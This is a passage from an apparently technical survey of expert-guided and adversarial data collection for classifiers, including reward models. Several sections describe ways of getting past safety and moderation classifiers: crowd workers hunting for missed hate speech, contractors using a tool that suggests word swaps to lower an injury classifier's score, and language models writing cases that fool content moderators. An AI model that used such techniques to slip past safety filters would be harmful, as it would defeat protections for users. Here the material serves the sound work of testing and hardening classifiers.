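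In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had real people search for pages that classifiers for hate speech and adult content missed. Checking pages at random finds these misses very slowly. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss. The reviewer would also see about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

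The system instead paid crowd workers to submit web addresses that the classifier would get wrong. The design took several attempts:

1. At first, workers had to wait minutes or hours for other people to judge their pages, so they could not tell whether their approach was working.
2. The team then showed the classifier's answer immediately. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than missed hate speech. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.
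3. The team split the job into two tasks, one for offensive pages classified as harmless and one for the reverse. It also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents per page.

Trusted reviewers judged the submissions. For comparison, student reviewers checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of classifier confidence. Such a sample contains more errors than a plain random one.

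| Classifier | Errors in the comparison sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. Most errors in the comparison sample were near misses. However, the percentages do not account for differences in effort. Workers could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the table leaves out the pages they looked at but did not submit.

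Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors formed patterns. A new model trained only on the workers' finds could separate the offensive pages from the harmless ones fairly well, so the errors were not just isolated cases. But workers who discover a type of error that pays may submit many similar pages, which would also make the set easy to learn. The new model did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds, so the two methods had found different weaknesses.

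The paper does not report retraining the original classifiers on the errors. It warns that adding too many extreme mistakes to the training data can do serious damage, so finding more errors does not guarantee a better model.

### Correcting a bone-marrow classifier

In medicine, the experts are often specialists who review a model's output. In *Automated bone marrow cytology using deep learning to generate a histogram* (2022), Moosavi Tayebi, Mu and colleagues trained a model to find and classify cells in images of bone marrow, which doctors examine to diagnose leukaemia and other blood diseases. The images were small tiles cut from scanned microscope slides, one slide per patient.

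For the first two rounds, a specialist labelled every cell by hand in 719 tiles from 32 slides. From the third round on, the current model labelled new tiles, especially those with rare cell types. Four specialists with 5 to 35 years of experience then corrected the cells it had missed or misclassified, and the team added the corrected tiles to the training data. This phase covered 2,766 tiles from another 74 slides and ended when performance levelled off. The table gives the mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many cells the model finds and how often its labels are right.

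| Round | How specialists labelled new tiles | Labelled objects in total | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By hand | 6,128 | 0.52 |
| 2 | By hand | 10,813 | 0.56 |
| 3 | By correcting the model | 14,004 | 0.64 |
| 4 | By correcting the model | 16,205 | 0.66 |
| 5 | By correcting the model | 18,491 | 0.69 |
| 6 | By correcting the model | 20,649 | 0.72 |
| 7 | By correcting the model | 22,629 | 0.74 |
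| 8 | By correcting the model | 24,735 | 0.75 |

Round 3 brought the largest gain, although it added fewer new labels than round 2. Some of that gain came from rare cells. The number of labelled megakaryocytes, the large cells that produce platelets, rose from 30 to 90, and the model's score on them rose from 0.52 to 0.77.

Moosavi Tayebi and colleagues call their method expected error reduction, but they describe no calculation of expected error. Specialists found the weaknesses by looking at the output.

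The study also reports no comparison with randomly chosen tiles, so the gain from 0.56 to 0.75 combines the effect of choosing tiles with the effects of more than twice as many labels and many more patients. Correcting a model's labels may take less time than labelling from scratch. That would let the specialists cover more tiles, but it wouldn't show whether they chose the right ones. The test cells may also have changed between rounds, because the scores come from cross-validation on a growing dataset.

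Reviewing a model's output may also make experts too willing to accept it. Two other specialists, who had not labelled any cells for the project, evaluated the finished model and agreed with it closely. Its mean average precision was above 0.90 in their evaluation, compared with 0.75 in cross-validation. One possible explanation is that people accept plausible labels they would not have chosen themselves. If this also happened during the corrections, some of the model's errors stayed in the training data.

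### Writing cases that fool a model

When the pool contains too few useful cases, people can write new ones. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers do this over three rounds. The resulting dataset, ANLI, was the most difficult test set in the experiments by Snijders and colleagues. Each worker received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a statement that fitted the label. The worker saw the model's prediction at once and kept trying until the model was wrong or the attempts ran out. Other workers checked the statements the model got wrong. The team then trained a new model on everything collected so far, including statements the old model had got right.

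| Round, Wikipedia passages only | Statements that were confirmed model errors | Average attempts | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | 6.9% | 7.4 | 5.6 minutes |

The model became harder to fool partly because of the new training data and partly because the team replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger language model, after round 1.

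A comparison with equal amounts of training data better isolates the effect of the ANLI cases. Replacing part of the ordinary training set with them raised accuracy from 45% to 73% on round 1 cases, from 26% to 43% on round 2, and from 27% to 42% on round 3. On two ordinary test sets, accuracy changed by half a percentage point at most. But the ANLI passages were longer than many in the ordinary data, so some of the gain may come from training on the same kind of passage as in the test.

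*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed this problem by assigning writers at random. The 741 crowd workers wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for fooling a model, while others wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. The team built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions for each passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions. The writers of both adversarial sets had tried to fool BERT.

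| Test set | Ordinary questions | All adversarial questions, random sample | Only questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP (often requires arithmetic) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped with other adversarial questions but usually hurt elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, and by more than ten points on six of those nine. DROP was an exception, but its question writers had also tried to fool a model.

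The writers' incentives probably explain much of this. BERT seemed to be good at questions about people and dates, so writers trying to fool it asked fewer of those and more that required reasoning with numbers. In some respects, the questions that fooled it were even less varied than those that didn't. Keeping only the questions that fooled it lowered performance on most tests, so a team that pays people to write hard cases should keep their failed attempts too.

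### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data. A model in the loop might be more useful over many rounds, because writers have to find new weaknesses as it improves. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this with 20 rounds of statements about ten passages. One group of crowd workers wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. For an independent test set, researchers wrote about 1,000 statements without a model to fool.

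Ordinary statements gave the best model for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements from the third group was the most accurate, at 84.4% compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, even though it had 10% fewer training cases because checkers had rejected more of the adversarial statements. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much to collect.

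The early lead of ordinary cases fits the theory of Hacohen and colleagues that typical cases are best for small budgets and hard ones for large budgets. The adversarial statements were also more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without the passage. A model that saw only the statement guessed the right label 75% of the time for ordinary statements and 70% for the third group's. The advantage of the third group's statements also carried over to a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with them and 83.1% with ordinary ones.

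This result conflicts less with Kaushik and colleagues' than it seems to. The test statements were about the same ten passages as the training statements, and each passage had several hundred training cases. On two outside test sets, all the models did about equally well, including the one trained on none of the new statements. Many rounds of hard cases can therefore teach a model to handle a narrow domain thoroughly, but the experiment gives no evidence that the benefit extends beyond that domain.

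### A safety classifier trained on its failures

Some teams care less about average accuracy than about avoiding rare, serious failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a harmless task to study this problem. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The team then added cases that had fooled it in three rounds:

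1. Contractors wrote 1,492 cases by hand.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased such cases, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements likely to lower the classifier's injury score.

Each time, the team removed the same number of ordinary excerpts, so all four classifiers' training sets were the same size. The team measured progress by how long contractors took to find a new failure.

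| Classifier | Time per failure, with the tool | Time per failure, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

Training on the failures already found doubled the time it took to find another, but some failures remained. The earlier classifiers had usually also misclassified the examples that the final one got wrong, so the extra training probably hadn't created many new weaknesses.

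Results on ordinary stories did not measurably change, with the first and final classifiers each missing two of 2,447 injuries. They missed so few partly because the team set a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations. With so few misses, ordinary test data could hardly show an improvement.

How long it takes to find a failure depends on who is looking. As the classifier improved, contractors tended to write borderline cases, such as a story that only implied a character's father had died earlier. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant failures involving direct injuries, partly because they tried different strategies. Doubling the time contractors need to find a failure therefore does not mean a more inventive attacker would need twice as long.

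### Language models as case writers

Crowd workers or contractors wrote most of the cases in these four studies, and language models have since taken over some of that work. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to write cases that fooled the classifier. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful content, reported that automated methods found more failures than human-written prompts and produced more varied ones.

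*Lost in Localization* (2025) describes a test for classifiers that moderate online content in Singapore, built by combining automated writing with human checks. A language model critiques each attempt to fool a classifier. Its instructions call for both harmful texts that the classifier lets through and harmless texts that it blocks. The model must also check that the texts are authentic and the ideas new. Checking for new ideas could reduce the repetition that occurs when human writers keep using a trick that works.

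The survey's comparison is about finding failures, and the Singapore project's cases are for testing classifiers, so neither result settles whether training on machine-written cases improves a classifier more than training on the same number written by experts. Experts may be most useful where the language model lacks the relevant knowledge, or for deciding which of its cases are realistic and correctly labelled.

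### What experts overlook

Experts can pick cases that are as repetitive as those a selection rule picks. In the first two rounds of ANLI, about a third of the cases that fooled the model relied on numbers, often dates and ages. If a team keeps adding the same type of error, its gains will shrink just as they would with a batch of near-duplicates.

Experts also miss types of error they don't think of. A doctor who looks for rare cells will find the kinds they know, but may not notice that the model fails on slides from a different scanner. Attenberg and Provost suggest guiding searchers away from cases the model recognises. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people more specific directions. A program summarises the model's confident predictions as simple rules, and workers receive a rule to challenge. For example, a rule might state that the model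 treats any page with medical terms as harmless, so a worker would look for offensive pages that contain such terms.

A team also can't tell how closely the cases experts pick match real use. A random sample lets it estimate how common each type of case is, and some selection rules let it correct for the skew because it knows each case's chance of selection. But nobody knows the chance that an expert would think of a particular case. The choice of test cases can greatly change the measured failure rate. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the final classifier missed 0.08% of injuries in ordinary stories but 100% of those in the cases that contractors wrote against it, because the tool accepted only cases that fooled it. Neither figure predicts how often it would fail with users who occasionally try to get around it.

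*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found the same conflict in simulations of people labelling documents. Adding search gave the classifier its first positive examples without making it worse on new documents, but the sampling methods that improved a classifier fastest did not give unbiased estimates of its performance. A team can avoid this conflict by training on expert-chosen cases and measuring performance on a separate random sample. That sample has to be very large when failures are rare. Ziegler and colleagues labelled 100,033 random excerpts, and their best and worst classifiers differed by a single missed injury.

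## What repeated rounds of retraining do to performance

Several things besides the number of labels change between rounds of retraining, so a learning curve over those rounds doesn't isolate the value of additional labels. The new model rescores every remaining case, the most useful cases have already left the pool, and the training set becomes less like the pool because a rule or an expert chose its cases.

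In Google's clickbait project, fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic were clickbait, but Krause and Chang report that about 40% of the ads in their final expert-labelled sets were positive. A model trained on such a set tends to give ordinary ads too high a probability of being clickbait. If an ad's chance of selection depended only on its class, the correction would be

True odds = model's odds × (odds of clickbait in the pool / odds of clickbait in the training set)

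An ad that the model gives a 50% chance of being clickbait has predicted odds of 1. If clickbait makes up 1% of the pool and 40% of the training set, the ad's true odds are (1/99) / (40/60) = 0.015, or a probability of 1.5%. This is only a rough guide, because selection depends on more than the class. Still, a rule that selects ads with predictions near 50% may pick different ads in the sixth round than in the first simply because the class mix has changed.

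The labels can change too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel the ImageNet photos, in which trained annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover. The team repeatedly revised class names and definitions during the work. After such a revision, the older labels follow different rules from the newer ones, and some may need relabelling before the rounds can be compared.

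The time per label can also fall. In *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026), annotators corrected a model's proposed labels in rounds of five images, and the median time per image fell substantially as the model improved. Performance plotted against annotation hours can therefore keep rising after performance plotted against the number of labels has begun to flatten.

### Correcting for selection

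Training minimises the average loss on the labelled cases. If the cases are a random sample, this average is a fair estimate of the loss on the whole pool, but if a rule has picked mostly difficult cases, the estimate is too high and the model may learn to fit the wrong mixture. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, remove this bias by giving each labelled case a weight. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases, it is

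Weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the rule picked that case from those still unlabelled. Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Suppose a team labels 100 cases from a pool of 1,000. If the rule was five times as likely as a random draw to pick the first case, that case gets a weight of 0.28. If it was half as likely, the weight is 1.90.

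A simpler version of the formula also removes the bias, but it gives early cases more weight than late ones even under random selection. In the same example, the first case would have a weight of 1.10 and the last 0.90. The version above avoids this, and its estimates usually vary less.

The correction is complete only if every unlabelled case has some chance of selection. Always taking the highest-scoring case gives the other cases no chance. A team can instead draw cases with probabilities that rise with their scores, or occasionally pick a case at random.

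Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved a linear regression, bringing its test loss close to the best possible with few labels. But the weights slightly worsened the loss and accuracy of a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. In variations of that experiment, training with the weights gave results similar to or slightly worse than training without them.

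The explanation is that two biases in the training loss partly cancel, so removing only one can leave a larger total error. Selecting difficult cases makes the loss too high. A flexible network also fits its training cases better than new ones, which makes the loss too low. The linear regression hardly overfitted, so it had no second bias to cancel the first. The same reasoning applies to Langford's example of four groups on a line, where a single boundary cannot fit every group.

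Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights mainly for models that are unlikely to overfit and for data with very unequal classes. They also recommend them for testing, where no fitting takes place. A team could then label the test cases where it expects the largest errors and still estimate performance on the whole pool. Google's project could not have corrected its test results this way, because its procedure gave most ads no chance of selection.

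### Starting again or continuing from the old weights

After each batch, the team can train a new model from scratch or continue training the previous one. Continuing is faster, but Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it can produce a worse model from the same data. They trained models on half of an image collection, continued training them on the whole collection, and compared them with models trained on the whole collection from random weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out images, with the same training algorithm used throughout.

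| Images and model | New start | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer network | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN, 18-layer network | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The two CIFAR-10 networks fitted their training images equally well, so a team that looked only at training performance would not notice the problem. In a second experiment, the network received 1,000 randomly chosen images per round, and the accuracy gap widened as the data grew. A continued model's learning curve can therefore flatten partly because of how the team trains the model, even if the new labels are still useful.

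Ash and Adams observed that new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already learned, so the two groups influenced training very unequally. Other learning rates and batch sizes could close the accuracy gap, but then training took about as long as starting again. Their remedy changes the weights at the start of each round:

Starting weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

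Multiplying the weights by λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the network less confident but mostly preserves its predictions. Old images then produce larger gradients again, closer in size to those of new images. At λ = 0.6, the network was as accurate as one trained from random weights and took much less time to train.

The gap may differ in a well-tuned project, because Ash and Adams did not use a learning-rate schedule or train on altered copies of the images, which are both common ways to improve accuracy. Pretrained models are a different case. When Ash and Adams moved a network from one image collection to another, starting from the old weights often helped if the new collection was small, but a fresh start was often better if it was large.

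In *Train Smarter, Not Harder*, Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2026) compared continuing from the previous round's weights with starting again from the pretrained weights, using language models on six text-classification tasks. They began with 200 labels and added 32 in each of 25 rounds, for 1,000 in total. Averaged over the tasks, the two methods' final F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were within a percentage point of each other. Continuing took 33–41% less time.

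However, continuing made the probabilities less reliable. The average of −ln P(true label) on the test data was 44–47% higher, mainly because of overconfidence. This could harm uncertainty sampling, but it probably had little effect here, since the F1 scores were nearly equal.

A third option, training only on the newest batch, was fastest. Compared with the best alternative, it lowered F1 by an average of 1.7 points with DistilBERT and 2.7 with BERT. With RoBERTa, the strongest of the three language models, F1 barely dropped.

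Omar and colleagues propose restarting in early rounds, when each batch changes the training set most, and continuing once the model has settled. One version switches when validation accuracy has barely changed for two rounds. It saved 15–32% of the time needed to restart every round and kept part of restarting's advantage in reliability. But the validation sets contained 477 to 1,596 labels that did not count towards the budget of 1,000. A team that has to pay for those labels might prefer to spend the money on computing and restart every round.

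### Correcting an AI's preference labels

The clearest round-by-round figures for a reward model come from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. A language model labels all the preference data first, and people correct a small part of it in each round:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair of answers, using a description of the task and criteria for a good answer.
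2. The team trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, the program calculates the reward gap, which is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other answer. It sorts the pairs by this gap.
4. It finds two points where the sorted gaps change sharply. Labels above the upper point are mostly correct, while labels below the lower point are more often wrong.
5. If the gap at the upper point is +3, say, the program reverses every label with a gap below −3 without asking anyone. People start labelling at the −3 point.
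6. The next training set combines the human-labelled pairs, each repeated several times, with AI-labelled pairs from the top of the list. The program leaves out AI-labelled pairs near the lower point, a step called back-off.
7. The team trains a new reward model, and steps 3 to 6 repeat.

The repetition and back-off are meant to give the human labels more weight in training, because the AI's labels far outnumber them. In a training set of 40,000 pairs, 1,600 human labels make up only 4%. Including each one four times raises this to 14%, and also dropping 60% of the AI-labelled pairs raises it to 29%.

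Xu and colleagues used two public datasets. HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset. GPT-4o mini supplied the first labels in this experiment, and each round added human labels for 4% of that quarter, or about 1,600 pairs for HH-RLHF and 930 for TL;DR. The table shows how often the reward model picked the preferred answer in test pairs, with gains in percentage points.

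| Round | HH-RLHF | Gain | TL;DR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI labels only) | 75.0% | | 74.7% | |
| 1 | 79.9% | 4.9 | 78.1% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 82.7% | 2.8 | 80.7% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 84.7% | 2.0 | 82.5% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 87.6% | 2.9 | 83.3% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 87.7% | 0.1 | 83.7% | 0.4 |

The first two rounds produced 61% of the total gain on HH-RLHF and 67% on TL;DR. The gains on TL;DR fell in every round, partly because fewer errors were left to correct. The share of remaining errors removed also fell, from 13% in the first round to 9% in the third and 2% in the fifth.

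The gains on HH-RLHF did not shrink steadily. The fourth round added more than the second or third, and the fifth added almost nothing. A team that stopped after the third round because the gains were shrinking would have missed 2.9 points. The table gives one figure per round and no measure of variation between runs, so the fourth-round jump could be chance. If the test contained 4,000 pairs, as another test in the same study did, the choice of test pairs alone would give each accuracy a standard error of about half a point, and differences between training runs would add to that.

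Xu and colleagues also ran the method without human labels, and with human labels but neither repetition nor back-off:

| Version | HH-RLHF, round 5 | TL;DR, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels without repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Retraining on AI labels that the reward model selected itself barely improved performance, so the gains depend on new information from people. But mixing human labels into the full set of AI labels also helped little, so how the team builds each round's training set can matter as much as which pairs it sends to people.

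This makes the comparison with random labelling hard to interpret. In another experiment, where GPT-4o supplied the first labels, the full method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random choice on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues describe the random baseline as adding human labels for randomly chosen pairs to the AI's labels, but they don't mention repetition or back-off. If the baseline used neither, the difference reflects both the choice of pairs and the greater influence given to human labels. The fairest test of selection would also repeat the randomly chosen labels four times and apply the same back-off.

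### Rounds compared with a single batch

By the fourth round, the method performed up to 4.2% better than when people labelled all the chosen pairs in one batch. Each new reward model can change the ranking, so later labels go to errors that the first model did not reveal. Subtracting 4.2 points from the four-round gains in the first table would still leave about two thirds of the gain on HH-RLHF and half of the gain on TL;DR, so a single batch probably brings much of the improvement.

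Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between labelling 4% and 8% of the quarter per round, so they recommend about two batches to save computing and waiting time. This fits the earlier finding that small batches of sentences worked as well as single sentences.

The best settings also changed between rounds. Repeating human labels many times helped at first, when there were few of them, but later increased the risk of overfitting. Strong back-off helped while the AI labels contained many errors, but removed useful variety once the data was cleaner. Keeping the settings fixed can therefore make the gains shrink sooner than necessary.

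### Who supplied the human labels

The "human" labels in these experiments came from the public datasets, and no one labelled new pairs. According to the appendix, Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted its scores, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as the correct answers in all experiments.

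Xu and colleagues did this because both datasets contain many labelling errors, which would be concentrated among the suspect pairs that their method sends to people. To test the effect, they trained chatbots on the original and the changed labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, then compared each chatbot's answers with those of the model before preference training. Training on the changed labels instead of the originals raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The changes probably removed more errors than they introduced, though a language model may also tend to pick the kind of answer that a reward model scores highly.

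The changed labels make the task easier than it would be in a real project. The simulated annotators' answers always match these labels, and a reward model could already reproduce all of them. Real annotators would disagree about some pairs, and the curve would probably flatten at a lower accuracy.

With initial labels from GPT-4o, the method reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF using human labels for 6% of the dataset, and 88.0% on TL;DR using 7%. The 6% and 7% are shares of the full datasets, but the method ran on a quarter of each, so people labelled 24% and 28% of the pairs in that quarter. The final reward model labelled the rest of the data. A team whose whole dataset was the size of that quarter could not expect the same accuracy from human labels for 6% of it.

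Chatbots trained on the resulting data had slightly higher win rates than those trained on the full set of changed human labels (58.1% vs. 55.7% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% vs. 60.2% on TL;DR). With 4,000 test prompts, differences of about two points are close to what chance could produce, so the results are good evidence that the method did no worse but only weak evidence that it did better.

In each of eight rounds, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tests the current reward model on human-labelled pairs, then retrieves new pairs similar to those the model got wrong or was unsure about. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p of 50% or less, it retrieves eight similar pairs. Above 50%, it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair at 60% leads to four new ones and a pair at 90% to one. Language models label the new pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples. One human label can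 therefore influence many training labels, but a mistake in it can spread the same way.

### Expert labels for Google's ad classifiers

Google's ad-safety project used much smaller rounds, in which experts judged pairs of neighbouring ads with opposite labels. If there were too many pairs for the experts to judge, they got those covering more of the data first. The six rounds on the easier task supplied about 400 ads for training and 250 for testing, or roughly 110 per round. The five rounds on the harder task supplied about 250 for training and 150 for testing, or roughly 80 per round.

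Krause and Chang compared these models with versions of them trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts.

| Model and task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
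| 3.25 billion parameters, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

For the larger model, a few hundred expert labels closed 44% of the gap to expert agreement on the easier task and 27% on the harder one. The smaller model gained almost nothing, although it matched its earlier performance with less than 0.5% as many labels. This may be because the selected ads were the most easily confused, and Gao and colleagues found that smaller models can learn from fewer of the difficult preference pairs than larger models can.

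Disagreement among the experts cannot fully explain why all four models levelled off so low, because the experts agreed with one another much more than any model agreed with them.

The comparison also does not show how much the selection contributed, because label quality and class balance changed at the same time. The crowd workers agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another, and Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. This suggests label quality accounts for a good part of the gain. About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads were positive, compared with 40% of the expert-labelled ones.

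The training data's class balance alone can change kappa considerably. Suppose a model catches 40% of clickbait and wrongly flags 5% of benign ads at a strict threshold, but catches 64% and wrongly flags 15% at a looser one. On a test set with 40% clickbait, its kappa is 0.38 at the strict threshold and 0.50 at the looser one, although it ranks the ads in the same order. A model trained on data with 5% positives may well be too strict for such a test set.

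Testing on selected ads probably favoured the models that had trained on similar ones, although the procedure also selected ads that were hard for those models to classify. Each round also added new test ads, so the test could change while the model was improving. Training a third group of models on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have separated the effect of selection from that of expertise. This would have required a way to find enough clickbait, since a random sample of 400 ads would contain fewer than four clickbait ads on average.

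### Lipids that chemists can make

In *MolQuery*, Broadbent, Vymětal and colleagues (2026) found that their model stopped improving after three of five batches. The model predicted whether chemists could make a given lipid (a fat-like molecule of the kind that carries mRNA in vaccines) in fewer than 15 reaction steps. Training started with 160 labelled lipids. In each round, a program chose 30 more for expert chemists, who labelled about 20 and skipped the rest.

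By the third batch, accuracy had risen from 64% to 72%, F1 from 0.67 to 0.78, and AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks the lipids, from 0.72 to 0.76. The first three batches contained 55 labels. The last two added 42 more but brought no further improvement.

The class mix also complicates this result. Of the 160 starting lipids, 76 were positive, meaning chemists judged that they could make them. The first three batches added 45 positive lipids and only ten negative ones. If the test lipids came from the growing dataset, a model that labeled every lipid positive would have gone from 47.5% to 56% accuracy without learning anything. AUROC does not depend on the class mix, so its rise is better evidence of learning, but that rise is also smaller.

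The pool changed between rounds as well. The first batch came from lipids assembled from known fragments. For the second and third, the team used lipids designed by a language model, because filtering out structures that are hard to make had left the first pool with too little variety. The last two batches came from a pool with lighter molecules added. The plateau coincides with a change of pool, so the study cannot show whether that change contributed to it.

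Broadbent and colleagues also compared their rule with random selection, using the labels they already had. Each of 200 runs started with 25 lipids and added ten at a time until the model reached 83% accuracy on 42 test lipids. This took 68 labels on average with the rule and 85 with random selection. But 34 of the 42 test lipids were positive, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 81%, and one more correct answer would bring it to 83%. Reaching the target is therefore weak evidence that the model could tell the two kinds of lipid apart.

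Broadbent and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels caused the plateau. Nine of the ten lipids with the highest loss had the same core structure, and different chemists had given them different answers. In a separate check of 30 lipids with more than one label, only one had conflicting labels. But with a sample this small, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 17%, and even a low average rate could hide frequent disagreement about one type of molecule. Broadbent and colleagues suggest sending lipids with high loss back for relabelling, as the methods for finding suspect labels do.

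### Telling a plateau from chance

Decisions about stopping often depend on differences too small to measure reliably. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), which revised a language model's instructions over several rounds instead of retraining it, treats two consecutive rounds with kappa gains below 0.02 as a sign that further work is unlikely to help. This rule is reasonable only if the test set is large. With 40% positive cases, a kappa of 0.56 measured on 250 ads has a standard error of about 0.05, and a kappa of 0.38 on 150 ads has one of about 0.08. Google's project used test sets of these sizes, so its models could have kept improving slowly without anyone being able to tell.

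Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 7,000 test labels, many more than the experts provided for training. Testing successive models on the same cases takes fewer labels, because the many cases that both models get right don't affect the comparison.

*From Tool to Teammate* also recommends keeping the version that does best on held-out data, since the latest one may be worse. But if a team picks the best of several rounds on a small test set, that version's score will usually be somewhat too high, because it was chosen partly by chance. The team can avoid this by scoring the chosen version once on a separate test set.

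An unchanged average can also hide changes in its parts. *ABot-ER* (2026) revised the training data for a model that helps robots perceive and plan. Because a gain in one ability may come with a loss in another, the team measured five abilities on 12 benchmarks in each round. It kept the questions, instructions and scoring fixed while comparing versions. If any of these changed, it treated older scores as comparable only after retesting the older models.

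## What limits the gains when annotation effort is fixed

When a model stops improving, the team has to decide whether more labels would help. A common approximation of the learning curve separates the error that labels can remove from the error that they cannot:

error = c + a / n^b

Here n is the number of labels and c is the error that remains however many labels of the same kind the team adds. The size of the removable part depends on a, and how fast it shrinks depends on b. With c = 0.05, a = 2 and b = 0.5, the error is 25% at 100 labels, 15% at 400 and 10% at 1,600, so halving the removable part takes four times as many labels.

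### Which part of the curve selection can change

A good selection rule usually lowers *a*. The table uses a hypothetical rule that reduces *a* from 2 to 1.4 and leaves *b* and *c* unchanged.

| Labels | Error, random selection | Error, selection rule | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.0% | 19.0% | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 15.0% | 12.0% | 3.0 points |
| 1,600 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.5 points |
| 6,400 | 7.5% | 6.75% | 0.75 points |

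Everywhere on the curve, the rule needs about half as many labels as random selection to reach the same error. But when both use the same number of labels, its lead shrinks from 6 points to 0.75. A rule that halves the number of labels needed may therefore improve accuracy only slightly when the number of labels is fixed.

A change in b has a larger effect, because the proportion of labels saved then grows as the target error falls. If a rule raised b from 0.5 to 0.6, the model would reach 10% error with about 470 labels instead of 1,600, and 6% error with about 6,800 instead of 40,000.

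Selection can raise c but cannot push it below the lowest error that the model and the labels allow. In Langford's example of four groups on a line, selection doubled the final error. Lowering c requires a better model, clearer class definitions or more information about each case.

A team can estimate c from three measurements of the error, each with four times as many labels as the one before. If D₁ is the first fall in error and D₂ the second, then

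c = last error − D₂² / (D₁ − D₂)

The errors of 25%, 15% and 10% give c = 5%, as they should, but the estimate is sensitive to chance variation. If chance raised only the last measurement to 11%, the estimate would be 8.3%, and if it lowered that measurement to 9%, the estimate would be zero. With 1,000 random test cases, a measured error of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Using the same test cases for all three measurements reduces this sensitivity.

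### How much theory allows selection to save

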